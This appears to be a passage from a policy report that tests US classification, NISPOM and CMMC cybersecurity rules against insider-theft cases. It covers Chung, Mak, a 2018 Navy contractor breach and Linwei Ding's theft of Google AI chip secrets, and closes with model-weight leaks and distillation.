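We can apply the NISPOM's current requirements one by one to Chung and Mak to see whether they would have stopped either man if officials had classified the papers he took.

Officials may not have been able to classify everything, because classification requires a government interest in the information. That interest is unclear for two of Chung's antenna papers, which had "Internal Research & Development" in their titles and covered technology that Rockwell had spent well over a million dollars developing. But by the time of the trial, Boeing was also using the antenna technology in "black programs", or secret government projects, so the same technology could evidently be sensitive in one project and unclassified in another.

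If the documents had been classified Secret, vetting would have changed little, because Chung held a Secret clearance from 1973 to 2002 and Mak apparently had one too. At Mak's sentencing, Carney said Mak had lied on his clearance forms, according to 6abc's *Engineer gets 24.5 years in prison*. Top Secret documents would have required a higher clearance, which would have given investigators another chance to catch a lie. But Chung downloaded shuttle specifications in late 2003, after the period for which Carney recorded a clearance. If the specifications had been Secret, Boeing could not have given him access without a current clearance.

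Chung's clearance already required him to disclose foreign travel and contacts with foreign officials, whatever papers he worked on. He hosted Gu several times in the early 1990s, dined with Chinese consular officials, and lectured about the space shuttle at universities in Beijing and Shanghai in 2001. Carney did not record whether Chung reported any of this. An honest report could have raised questions years earlier, but classifying the papers would not have made him more likely to report honestly.

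Storage rules would have made more difference. Boeing didn't lock up the antenna papers at all, so a safe and a check at the end of each day would have been new obstacles. But they might not have stopped Chung, because locked storage is less effective against people who are authorized to open it. He took the Delta IV papers home even though Boeing's own rules for them resembled the NISPOM's.

Some evidence suggests that both men treated classified papers differently from unclassified ones. According to Cline, none of Chung's material was classified, although he had held a Secret clearance for 29 years. Prosecutors said Mak copied classified papers from the company's safe but kept the copies at the office. Stricter rules or harsher penalties may have deterred both men from taking classified papers home. But much of Chung's work may have been unclassified, and either man could have passed on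 classified information without keeping a copy. If the prosecutors were right about Mak, the safe also did not stop him from copying the papers and keeping the copies outside it.

Document control would have protected Chung's documents less if they had been classified Secret rather than Top Secret, because annual inventories and transfer records are required only for Top Secret material. An inventory can show that an original is missing, but it can't detect an unrecorded printout. Many of Chung's papers were printouts from the shuttle database, which was already restricted to users with a password and a need to know.

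Closer monitoring of the database could have caught Chung. About 600 of his specifications were marked with a date and time, and he had printed 514 of these between learning of his layoff and leaving for China in September 2002. Anyone who connected the printing, the layoff and the trip would have had good reason to ask questions. The NISPOM's insider-threat program now makes a senior official responsible for combining facts like these.

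Even years later, export law had not led Boeing to control its files that tightly. In a charging letter to Boeing, the State Department described more than 100 unauthorized downloads of files containing ITAR technical data by foreign employees between 2013 and 2018. Boeing disclosed these violations itself, so it could detect them afterward but had not prevented them.

A stricter need-to-know rule might have kept the Delta IV papers from Chung, who reportedly had no work on the rocket. Boeing already limited access to engineers who needed the papers, but breaking that rule would have had more serious consequences if the papers had been classified. A colleague who gave him a Secret paper without checking that he needed it would have committed a security violation, and a company that tolerates such violations can lose its clearance. Managers would therefore have had a stronger reason to enforce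 the rule.

Government inspection would probably have mattered more at Power Paragon, whose head of security did not know engineers were taking NOFORN papers home. If the papers had been Secret, outside reviewers might have discovered the practice by asking employees about it, and the company would have had to end it. But reviewers can search only areas the company controls, so they could not have searched a crawl space under an engineer's house. The FBI uncovered Chung's collection through its investigation of Mak.

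The clearest effect of classification in Mak's case would have been that he could not lawfully present the papers at open engineering meetings, so he would have lost his public-domain defense. Boeing's engineers would also have had to keep any classified antenna data out of their talk at the NASA-sponsored conference. However, storage rules do not cover what an engineer remembers. Chung knew the shuttle's fuselage well enough to lecture on it, and in 1985 he offered a Chinese official information about the shuttle while acknowledging that such information was "classified as secret". A classification marking alone would probably not have deterred him.

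Classification would have simplified the prosecutions, because the government could have used the Espionage Act without proving reasonable measures or relying on the Munitions List. It might not have lengthened Chung's sentence, because Carney had already started from level 30, which is also the starting point for Secret information.

Other people with clearances have taken classified information despite these rules. Alexander Ma, a former CIA officer who had held a Top Secret clearance, received ten years in prison for conspiring to commit espionage, according to the Department of Justice. Henry Frese passed Secret and Top Secret information to two journalists and an overseas consultant, according to the *Government's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2020). Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 bomber, gave China classified information about stealth technology. These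 cases show that the rules can fail, but we cannot use them to estimate how often, because deterred thefts leave no court records.

The NISPOM would probably have reduced how much Chung could take. Moving 300,000 pages out of approved safes over many years, past daily checks and regular inspections, would have been far riskier than taking them from an ordinary office. An engineer with a clearance could still have taken a few papers at a time, and Chung's six economic-espionage convictions rested on six documents. A limit on volume would have helped even less against Mak, since the two papers he was convicted of trying to export fit on one disc.

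## The 2018 Navy contractor breach and the rules for unclassified defense data

Mak and Chung took papers and discs out of their workplaces a little at a time. In January and February 2018, hackers copied 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor's computers, according to The Washington Post's *China hacked a Navy contractor*, which cited officials speaking anonymously about an open investigation. That is roughly twenty times the size of Chung's 300,000 pages, which would fill about 30 gigabytes if each page were scanned at 100 kilobytes.

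Officials did not name the contractor but said it worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island, which develops submarines and underwater weapons. Much of the material concerned Sea Dragon, a closely held project to develop a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, according to Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018). The hackers also took signals and sensor data, the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit, and submarine radio room information about cryptographic systems. Officials blamed China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, according to Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018).

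The contractor kept all of this on an unclassified network. Yet the Navy asked The Washington Post to withhold some details of the missile project because publishing them could harm national security, and the newspaper agreed. That reason is close to the test for classifying information. The request doesn't prove that the stolen files met the test, since officials may have told the reporters things that were not in the files.

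### Classification by compilation

Each stolen item was unclassified, but the collection might have counted as classified, according to HotHardware's *Chinese Hack US Navy Contractor And Steal Secret Weapons Program Data*. In a hypothetical case, a parts order lists the diameter of a new missile, a shipyard schedule shows that one submarine is getting launch tubes of that diameter, and a travel booking places the missile's engineers at a test range in September. Each document reveals little on its own, but someone with all three could work out which submarine will carry the missile and roughly when. An official might well consider that information Secret.

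Obama's 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify such a compilation only if the combined items reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. Volume alone is therefore not enough, and a compilation of only three short papers may qualify.

A contractor that suspects it holds such a compilation must ask the agency, unless a government classification guide already classifies the facts as Secret when combined.

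The rule works best for a report, because the author gathers the facts and can judge what they reveal together. Files on a shared server come from many people over several years, and possibly nobody reads them together before a thief copies the whole drive. No public account indicates whether an official had considered the Navy contractor's files as a compilation before the theft, so we cannot tell whether the contractor broke this rule.

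Contractors and program offices also have reasons not to search closely for compilations. If an official had classified the Sea Dragon collection, the contractor would have had to move it to a system approved for classified work, and engineers would have needed clearances for design work that had not required them. The alternative, dividing the files so that no single system holds enough to reveal the secret, makes it harder for colleagues to work together.

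### The rules already in force in 2018

The rules for contractors' unclassified networks mostly predate the breach. President Obama created the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) program by executive order in 2010 to replace a jumble of agency labels such as "For Official Use Only". The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) applies the program to its suppliers through their contracts. The main clause is DFARS 252.204-7012, part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the department's purchasing rules.

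The clause, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding covered defense information and cyber incident reporting* (2022), requires "adequate security", meaning measures in proportion to the likelihood and consequences of a loss. It protects "covered defense information", which is CUI that the department supplied for the contract or that the contractor collected, developed or used to carry it out. The clause applies whether or not the contractor has a facility clearance, and the contractor must pass the same duties on to subcontractors that handle the data.

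A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must report it to the department within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected computers for 90 days, and give investigators access if they ask. Navy spokesmen pointed to the reporting duty after the 2018 theft. ClearanceJobs' *China Steals U.S. Submarine Information* (2018) observed that the theft was discovered only after the data was gone. Reporting within 72 hours can help the Navy work out what China knows, but cannot recover the stolen files.

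The clause takes its security measures from Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 2 contains 110 requirements in 14 groups, including access control, logging, staff screening and the handling of paper and discs. Most are one sentence long, such as the requirements to limit system access to authorized users and to control and monitor remote access. NIST published a third revision in 2024, but the department still requires its contractors to follow Revision 2.

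The clause gave contractors until December 31, 2017 to implement the standard, and the hackers breached the Navy contractor the next month. The data China stole was therefore covered by a safeguarding rule, unlike much of the paper in the Mak and Chung cases. But the United States had no regular way to check whether contractors complied. Companies mostly vouched for their own compliance, and the department accepted a written security plan with a schedule for closing any gaps. In July 2019, the department's inspector general reported that the contractors it had examined did not consistently implement the required controls.

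Another defense clause bears on Mak's conference papers. According to the Department of Defense, it forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract to outsiders without the contracting officer's written approval, with exceptions for information already in the public domain and for some research. Under this clause, an engineer who presented a paper on the project without approval would put the employer in breach, whether or not the paper contained technical data. The clause therefore works like a transfer rule, though the remedy is against the employer.

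### CMMC levels and scores

The Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program in early 2020 and simplified it the next year. The program added few security requirements for most companies. *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*, published by CSIAC, a Defense Department information center, describes the program's purpose as checking that a company had put the existing requirements in place before awarding it a contract.

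The program has three levels, and a contractor's level depends on the information it handles. SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Compliance Roadmap*, a vendor's guide, lists the number of requirements at each level.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessment as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information about a federal contract that is not CUI | 15 basic ones | By the company, every year |
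| 2 | CUI | The 110 in NIST 800-171 | By an outside assessor in most cases, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programs | More than 130 | By the government, every three years |

The department expected about 37% of its suppliers to need Level 2. About 35% of all suppliers would need an outside assessment, and 2% could assess themselves, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Private firms authorized by an accreditation body do the outside assessments. Subcontractors that handle CUI under a contract requiring an outside assessment would need one too.

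In a Level 2 assessment, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters. Because many requirements carry more than one point, the score can fall as low as −203. A company with at least 88 points can receive a conditional status, which gives it 180 days to fix the remaining gaps. Those gaps must mostly be one-point items. Level 1 companies must meet all 15 requirements from the start.

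Under the final contract rule, a company without a current CMMC status cannot receive a contract that requires one. A company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies. The department had proposed requiring contractors to report certain lapses in security or certification status during a contract, but it dropped several of these requirements, according to Mondaq's *CMMC Contract Clauses Finalized*. The department therefore relies heavily on the annual affirmation to learn that a company's security has slipped between assessments.

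### The phase-in and the 2026 suspension

The department planned to introduce the program in four phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025 and focused on self-assessments. Phase 2 would make outside assessments mandatory a year later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Level 3 assessments would follow in November 2027, and the program would apply in full in November 2028, according to GovDataHosting's *The Self-Assessment Grace Period Is Ending*.

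On July 13, 2026, four months before Phase 2 was due to begin, the department suspended it and ordered a 60-day review of the whole program. Phase 1, the DFARS clause, the 110 requirements, the 72-hour reporting duty and the annual affirmations all stayed in place, as Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight explained in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

Lawyers and officials differed on whether the department could still require an outside assessment. Fuentes and colleagues wrote that it could do so at its discretion under Phase 1. But the Department of War's instructions to contracting officers, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), permit program offices to include only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. A companion memo tells officials to remove outside and government assessments from solicitations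 and existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026). The instructions are the better guide to what officials will do, and they leave little room for outside assessments while the suspension lasts.

The department has not abolished the CMMC program. Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* noted that a September revision of the instructions kept the older text on when contracts must include the CMMC clause. Until November 9, 2028, program offices choose whether a contract needs a CMMC level. After that date, any contract for which a company's own systems handle CUI or nonpublic contract information must include the clause. In late October 2026, the review's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

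In late 2026, a defense contractor that holds CUI must meet 110 security requirements, score itself and have an official vouch for the score. The government can still evaluate contractors itself, but outside assessors will examine most companies only if those companies choose to pay for it.

### Evidence on compliance

Few companies had passed an outside assessment when the department suspended the requirement. LowerPlane's *CMMC 2.0* (2026), a vendor's blog post, counted about 1,042 of 76,598 companies (1.4%) with a Level 2 or Level 3 certification in early 2026. The post describes the 76,598 as "registered DoD contractors", but that figure matches the department's estimate of how many companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment. The department has well over 200,000 suppliers.

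A rate of 1.4% suggests that the November deadline was unrealistic. On a three-year cycle, 76,598 companies would need about 25,500 assessments a year. LowerPlane put the number of active assessors at under 600, so each would have to complete more than 40 a year even if an assessment needed only one assessor. The low rate doesn't mean that the other 98.6% of companies had poor security, because outside certification was not yet mandatory.

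Survey results are mixed and mostly come from firms that sell compliance products. Two vendor surveys described in Kovacs (2026), *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, found that contractors had become more confident about their compliance while their ability to prove it lagged. After the suspension, the assessment firm Redspin found that most of its respondents had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Companies that answer such surveys probably take the rules more seriously than those that don't.

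In January 2025 the department's inspector general reported that the department had not effectively implemented its process for authorizing assessors.

The most detailed evidence comes from lawsuits. The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. Fuentes and colleagues cite two recent settlements involving false security scores, one for $4.6 million and the other for $875,000.

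The larger settlement was with MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor. According to the Department of Justice, the company gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the right score was −142, but the company did not correct it until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. The smaller settlement was with Georgia Tech's research corporation. The government alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defense research had not run antivirus software, and that the university had reported a score of 98 for a computing environment that did not exist.

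Two other settlements in 2025 concerned the same standard. Raytheon and Nightwing, which had taken over the business involved, agreed to pay $8.4 million over an internal system that Raytheon had used for 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. Aero Turbine and its investor, Gallant Capital, agreed to pay $1.75 million, partly because the company had given sensitive defense files to a software firm in Egypt.

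These cases don't show how common false scores are, because they involve only companies that the government caught or that came forward. But MORSECORP's score was off by 246 points on a scale from −203 to 110, and it went uncorrected in the department's self-assessment system for more than two years. An outside assessor would very likely have noticed the error.

Outside assessments may also have helped enforce export law. Industry reports cited by Fuentes and colleagues suggest that assessors had been finding ITAR and EAR violations that companies did not know about. This makes sense, because an assessor who asks where a company keeps its controlled drawings and who can open them will sometimes find that a foreign employee can. With fewer outside assessments, companies are more likely to learn of such mistakes only after the data has left the company.

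### The dispute over cost

Contractors object most to the cost. The Small Business Administration estimates that third-party certification can cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The agency also said that compliance costs affect more than 100,000 small businesses. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cited a total of over $7 billion for small firms. That would average about $70,000 per firm across 100,000 firms, so $593,800 is probably closer to the worst case than to the typical one.

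The department's own figures, as reported by Fuentes and colleagues, are lower: about $105,000 for an outside assessment, and $148,200 for a small business's first year of meeting the 110 requirements, or $543,400 for a larger one's. By these figures, the suspension saves a small firm the $105,000 but not the $148,200, because the requirements remain in force.

When the Defense Department wrote the CMMC rule, it answered complaints about cost by separating the cost of meeting the security requirements from the cost of being assessed. It argued that contractors had already agreed to meet the requirements by the 2017 deadline, so only the assessment was a new cost. The argument is fair for companies that had signed the clause and done little, but it is less helpful to a small machine shop deciding whether to bid for defense work at all, because the shop has to pay both costs.

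In 2026 the department largely accepted the contractors' position. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the program created "prohibitive compliance costs" and had too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). Michael Duffey, the undersecretary for acquisition, said the pause would keep companies from leaving the defense industry. Both officials said the department was not relaxing security itself.

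The department then asked industry which controls protect CUI best and which cost the most for the least benefit. It received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors also complained that officials mark CUI inconsistently. A company that cannot tell which files are CUI will either pay to protect too much or leave some CUI exposed. Davies said she wanted the program to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Universities asked for more flexible requirements (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026).

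Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department who helped create the program, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, rejected the charge of bureaucracy on the grounds that private companies carry out the assessments, but it supported reducing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. The Cyber AB has an interest in the program's survival, as contractors do in avoiding its costs.

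The suspension keeps the standard but removes much of the checking, even though evidence from before CMMC suggested that checking was the weak part. A cheaper option would be to require outside assessments only for programs whose data would do the most damage if stolen, such as Sea Dragon. But officials would have to identify those collections of data in advance, and nobody seems to have treated the Navy contractor's files as one before the 2018 breach.

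### Testing the standard against Chung's conduct

Network intruders were the main reason for CMMC, but many of the 110 requirements also apply to employees. We can test those requirements against three things Chung did, assuming for now that all of his papers were CUI under a defense contract and that Boeing followed Revision 2.

Chung printed hundreds of shuttle specifications between his layoff notice and his trip to China. The requirement to limit access to authorized users (3.1.1) would not have stopped him, since the database already had a password and he was an authorized user. "Least privilege" (3.1.5), which restricts users to the access their work requires, might have cut him off from some of the files, depending on how finely Boeing divided them. Many companies would give a forward-fuselage stress analyst like Chung access to the whole shuttle library.

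The logging requirements would have helped more. A company must keep logs that trace actions to individual users (3.3.1 and 3.3.2) and must review and correlate them to investigate suspicious activity (3.3.5). It must also protect systems holding CUI during and after personnel actions such as terminations (3.9.2), so the layoff was a reason to check his access. But Revision 2 doesn't set a limit on downloads or define a suspicious number, so catching him would have depended on how the company's staff carried out the reviews. A company that looked only for signs of outside hackers could keep perfect logs and still miss an employee who printed hundreds of files before a trip.

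The standard covers paper as well as computers. A company must physically control and securely store media that contain CUI (3.8.1), keep track of them when they leave controlled areas (3.8.5) and enforce safeguards at other work sites, including homes (3.10.6). Under these rules, neither Boeing nor Power Paragon could have let engineers decide how to keep CUI at home.

However, the requirements contain little about how to catch someone who ignores them. Revision 2 has no equivalent of the NISPOM's system for detecting unauthorized removal. An assessor would read the company's policy, interview employees and look around the plant, but would not search anyone's home. The requirements on transport and home work sites are also worth only one point each, so a company could fail both and still receive a conditional Level 2 status.

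Chung hid some of the markings on his printouts with correction fluid. Under requirement 3.8.4, the company must mark media with CUI labels and distribution limits. Boeing's database had already printed identifying details on the pages, but no marking rule can prevent someone from covering them at home.

Logging again works better. Even if Chung covered his name and the date on every sheet, Boeing's server could still have a record that he had printed it, and requirement 3.3.8 obliges companies to protect such records from alteration. Investigators could match the page to the log if the company still had logs from that time. The standard mostly lets the company decide how long to keep logs, which is a weakness when someone collects papers for decades, as Chung did.

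Because Revision 2 is a computer-security standard, it is reasonable that it would have done the most about the downloads, where the company could see what he was doing, and the least about what he did with the paper afterward.

### Data outside the rules

Assuming that all of Chung's papers were CUI under a defense contract overstates the protection DFARS clauses would have given them, because those clauses apply only to defense contracts and the shuttle belonged to NASA. Even today, the clause would not by itself protect shuttle specifications that Boeing held solely for NASA. Fuentes and colleagues reported that in June 2026 the council that writes government-wide purchasing rules updated a proposal to extend similar requirements to CUI under all federal contracts. If the council adopts it, the specifications would come under much the same rules as Navy data.

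That change would not apply to information a company developed for itself. Judging by their titles, two of Chung's antenna papers may have contained such information. If Boeing paid for the research behind them, kept the results in its own systems and did not use them on a government contract, they were not CUI, and no contract clause governed how Boeing stored them. That could change if Boeing later used the same design on a contract, because the clause covers information a contractor uses in performing one.

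The 110 requirements apply to systems that hold CUI, so if a company keeps its own designs on the same network, the same passwords, logs and encryption protect both. But securing the whole network this way is expensive, which gives companies a strong reason to separate the two. GovDataHosting, which sells managed "enclaves" (small, separate systems), advertises that moving CUI into one reduces the scope of compliance by 40% to 60%. The rest of the company's network, including research it paid for itself, then falls outside the assessment, so the company can reach 110 points even if its most valuable private designs are on a poorly protected server.

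The standard also doesn't apply to companies that have no government contract. They sign no clause, report no score and make no affirmation that could expose them to the False Claims Act. Even a company that sells to the department avoids the clause if its contracts are solely for commercial off-the-shelf items. Congress or an agency would need another legal basis to impose security rules on such firms, and proposals for AI developers raise the same issue.

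## Linwei Ding and Google's AI trade secrets

Among cases at AI companies, Linwei Ding's is the closest parallel to Chung's. Ding was a software engineer at Google, which designs its own AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into supercomputers. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. During that year one Chinese startup recruited him, and by the end of it he was setting up another. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

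### What Ding took

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), chips used to train and run AI models, work efficiently in Google's data centers. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google developed itself: the chip's internal specifications, the machines and systems that use it, and the software that divides work among many chips. Two more cover Google's GPU machines and their software, and the last two cover a custom network card and its software.

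The files described how to build and run the machines that train a model. None of these trade secrets were model weights, so a rival who had all of them would still have needed to get the chips and do the training.

At trial, the government counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. That is less than 5% of what agents found at Chung's house. Prosecutors claimed trade secrets in only 105 of the documents. They argued these would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to build.

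### How the copying went unnoticed

Ding copied the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors wrote that this method helped him evade immediate detection. They did not explain how, but a PDF of someone's notes was probably harder for Google's monitoring software to recognize than an original design document.

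Google monitored its employees' computer use closely. It logged file transfers, including transfers to personal storage services, and used software to watch for certain kinds of data leaving the network. It also combined badge records and login locations in a database that software and human analysts checked for suspicious activity. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, security staff would receive an "Impossible Location Signal". Employees who traveled to China automatically lost some of their network access.

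Even so, Ding uploaded files for almost a year, and Google did not discover those uploads until nearly eight months after he stopped. Google first became suspicious in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. Ding told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted any nonpublic Google information in his possession. He did not mention the 1,000 or more files from the previous year, and Google does not seem to have searched his older activity then.

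Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned on December 26. About three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing the month before as a startup's chief executive. The company locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

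Google's investigators also found security-camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when he was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identified the employee as one of Ding's former interns. If Ding had logged in from a Chinese address on any of those days, the mismatch with his badge scans should have set off the location alarm, but prosecutors did not mention an alert.

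Google therefore had the evidence in its logs long before anyone acted on it. Similarly, Chung's employer had evidence, not yet acted on, of the specifications he printed between his layoff notice and his trip to China.

### The dispute over reasonable measures

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. The 2025 version charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each per category of documents.

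Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, partly because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. Some of the information was also already public in patents. "No one seemed to know what the system was," his attorney Grant Fondo said of Google's confidentiality labels, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

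The access figure is hard to reconcile with prosecutors' allegation in the indictment that Google restricted these trade secrets to employees whose jobs involved the subject. If the defense was right, the restriction did little to limit access to many of the documents. But Google also had guards, badge readers, confidentiality agreements, security training and monitoring systems.

The jury had to mark on its verdict form which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen. After three hours, it found him guilty on all 14 counts. News reports did not list the marked documents, so it is unclear whether they included the ones that the most employees could open.

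The verdict is consistent with the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Chung's antenna papers. That court's decisions bind federal judges in San Francisco, and Google had done more to protect its files than Boeing had to protect those papers.

### Intent to benefit China

Theft of trade secrets requires that the thief intend to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and know or intend that the theft will injure the owner. Economic espionage instead requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Neither crime requires the thief to use the information, so Fondo's argument that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" helped only as evidence of what Ding had intended.

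There was strong evidence of a commercial motive. About three weeks after Ding's first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, began emailing him about a job as its chief technology officer. The salary was about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent five months in China, where he met potential investors for Rongshu, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He later sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform containing the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria refused to order a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). Earlier that month he had also rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger,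 *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*, 2026).

The evidence about the Chinese government came later and was weaker. In November 2023 Ding circulated a presentation that cited national policies on AI. In December he prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent program, writing that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. A Zhisuan memo from the same month discussed serving government agencies and universities.

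Before the trial, Chhabria read the espionage law broadly. He ruled that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, that the thief need not have disclosed anything, and that the benefit could be strategic or reputational as well as economic, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit China's government and not just himself.

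Timing became the prosecutors' main problem, because the charged thefts ended in April 2023 but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with government bodies started in September. They argued that jurors could infer he had planned to do so all along. Chhabria called that "too great a leap" at a hearing in May 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

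Prosecutors also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files from the cloud to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was already interested in government customers. Chhabria doubted that someone could steal the same information again by moving it to another device. At a June hearing he added that prosecutors had not presented the downloads to the jury as a theft.

On August 20, 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of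 economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

Chung's prosecutors had avoided a similar problem by relying on possession. Ding still had the files in December 2023, but the counts against him covered possession only up to April 17, 2023. If prosecutors had charged him with possession through December, they would have had evidence of his intent from within the charged period. Even then, the judge might have decided that Ding wanted only to make money.

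### The sentence and the sanctions

Each theft conviction carried a maximum of ten years in prison (US Department of Justice, 2026). On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller reported a $2,500 fine in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but Business Today reported a $25,000 fine in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

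Chung's sentence was about sixteen times as long, largely because his judge applied the guideline for national defense information to his conviction for acting as a foreign agent, a charge Ding never faced. Chhabria also seems to have thought Ding was not a skilled thief. His August order included the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

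Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of Chinese entities sanctioned at five. The department did not need an espionage conviction to impose the sanctions.

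### Comparison with Chung

| | Chung | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the data | Unclassified company documents, some of them export-controlled, mostly about space and military programs | Unclassified company documents about Google's own data centers |
| Safeguards | Guards, training and confidentiality agreements, with locked storage for only some papers | Similar measures, plus transfer logs and automated alerts |
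| Time to detection | About two decades after he first sent material to China, through the FBI's investigation of Mak | 19 months after the first upload, once Google learned of his startup |
| Convictions that stood | Economic espionage, acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy and lying to the FBI | Trade-secret theft |

Google's files had even less connection to the government than Chung's papers did. Prosecutors did not link Google's files to any government contract. Without such a link, the files would not have been CUI, and officials ordinarily could not have classified them.

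Google chose its own safeguards, which, like the NISPOM's insider-threat program, combined different kinds of records about employees. But the NISPOM also limits non-citizens' access and has rules on foreign contacts and travel, which would have added some obstacles. Google told employees to report remote work abroad and prohibited conflicting outside jobs, but Ding never disclosed his ties to either startup.

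Detection was faster partly because computers can log every upload, whereas Boeing had no similar record of the papers Chung carried home. But someone can copy thousands of files much faster than boxes of paper, so 19 months was ample time to pass them on.

The legal difference matters most for future AI cases. Chung corresponded with Chinese officials for years, while Ding dealt mainly with startups and investors. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. An engineer who stole AI technology for a private Chinese company might avoid the heavier espionage charge, even if the Chinese military later got it from that company. Prosecutors brought no export charges against Ding, so the jury did not have to decide whether export law controlled the files.

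### Known thefts of model weights

As of early December 2026, no theft of a frontier developer's closed weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The best-known loss of weights was a leak in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. Nobody had to break into Meta's systems, because Meta had already sent copies to people outside the company.

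The White House has also accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web noted. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which can transfer some of the original model's abilities without transferring its weights.

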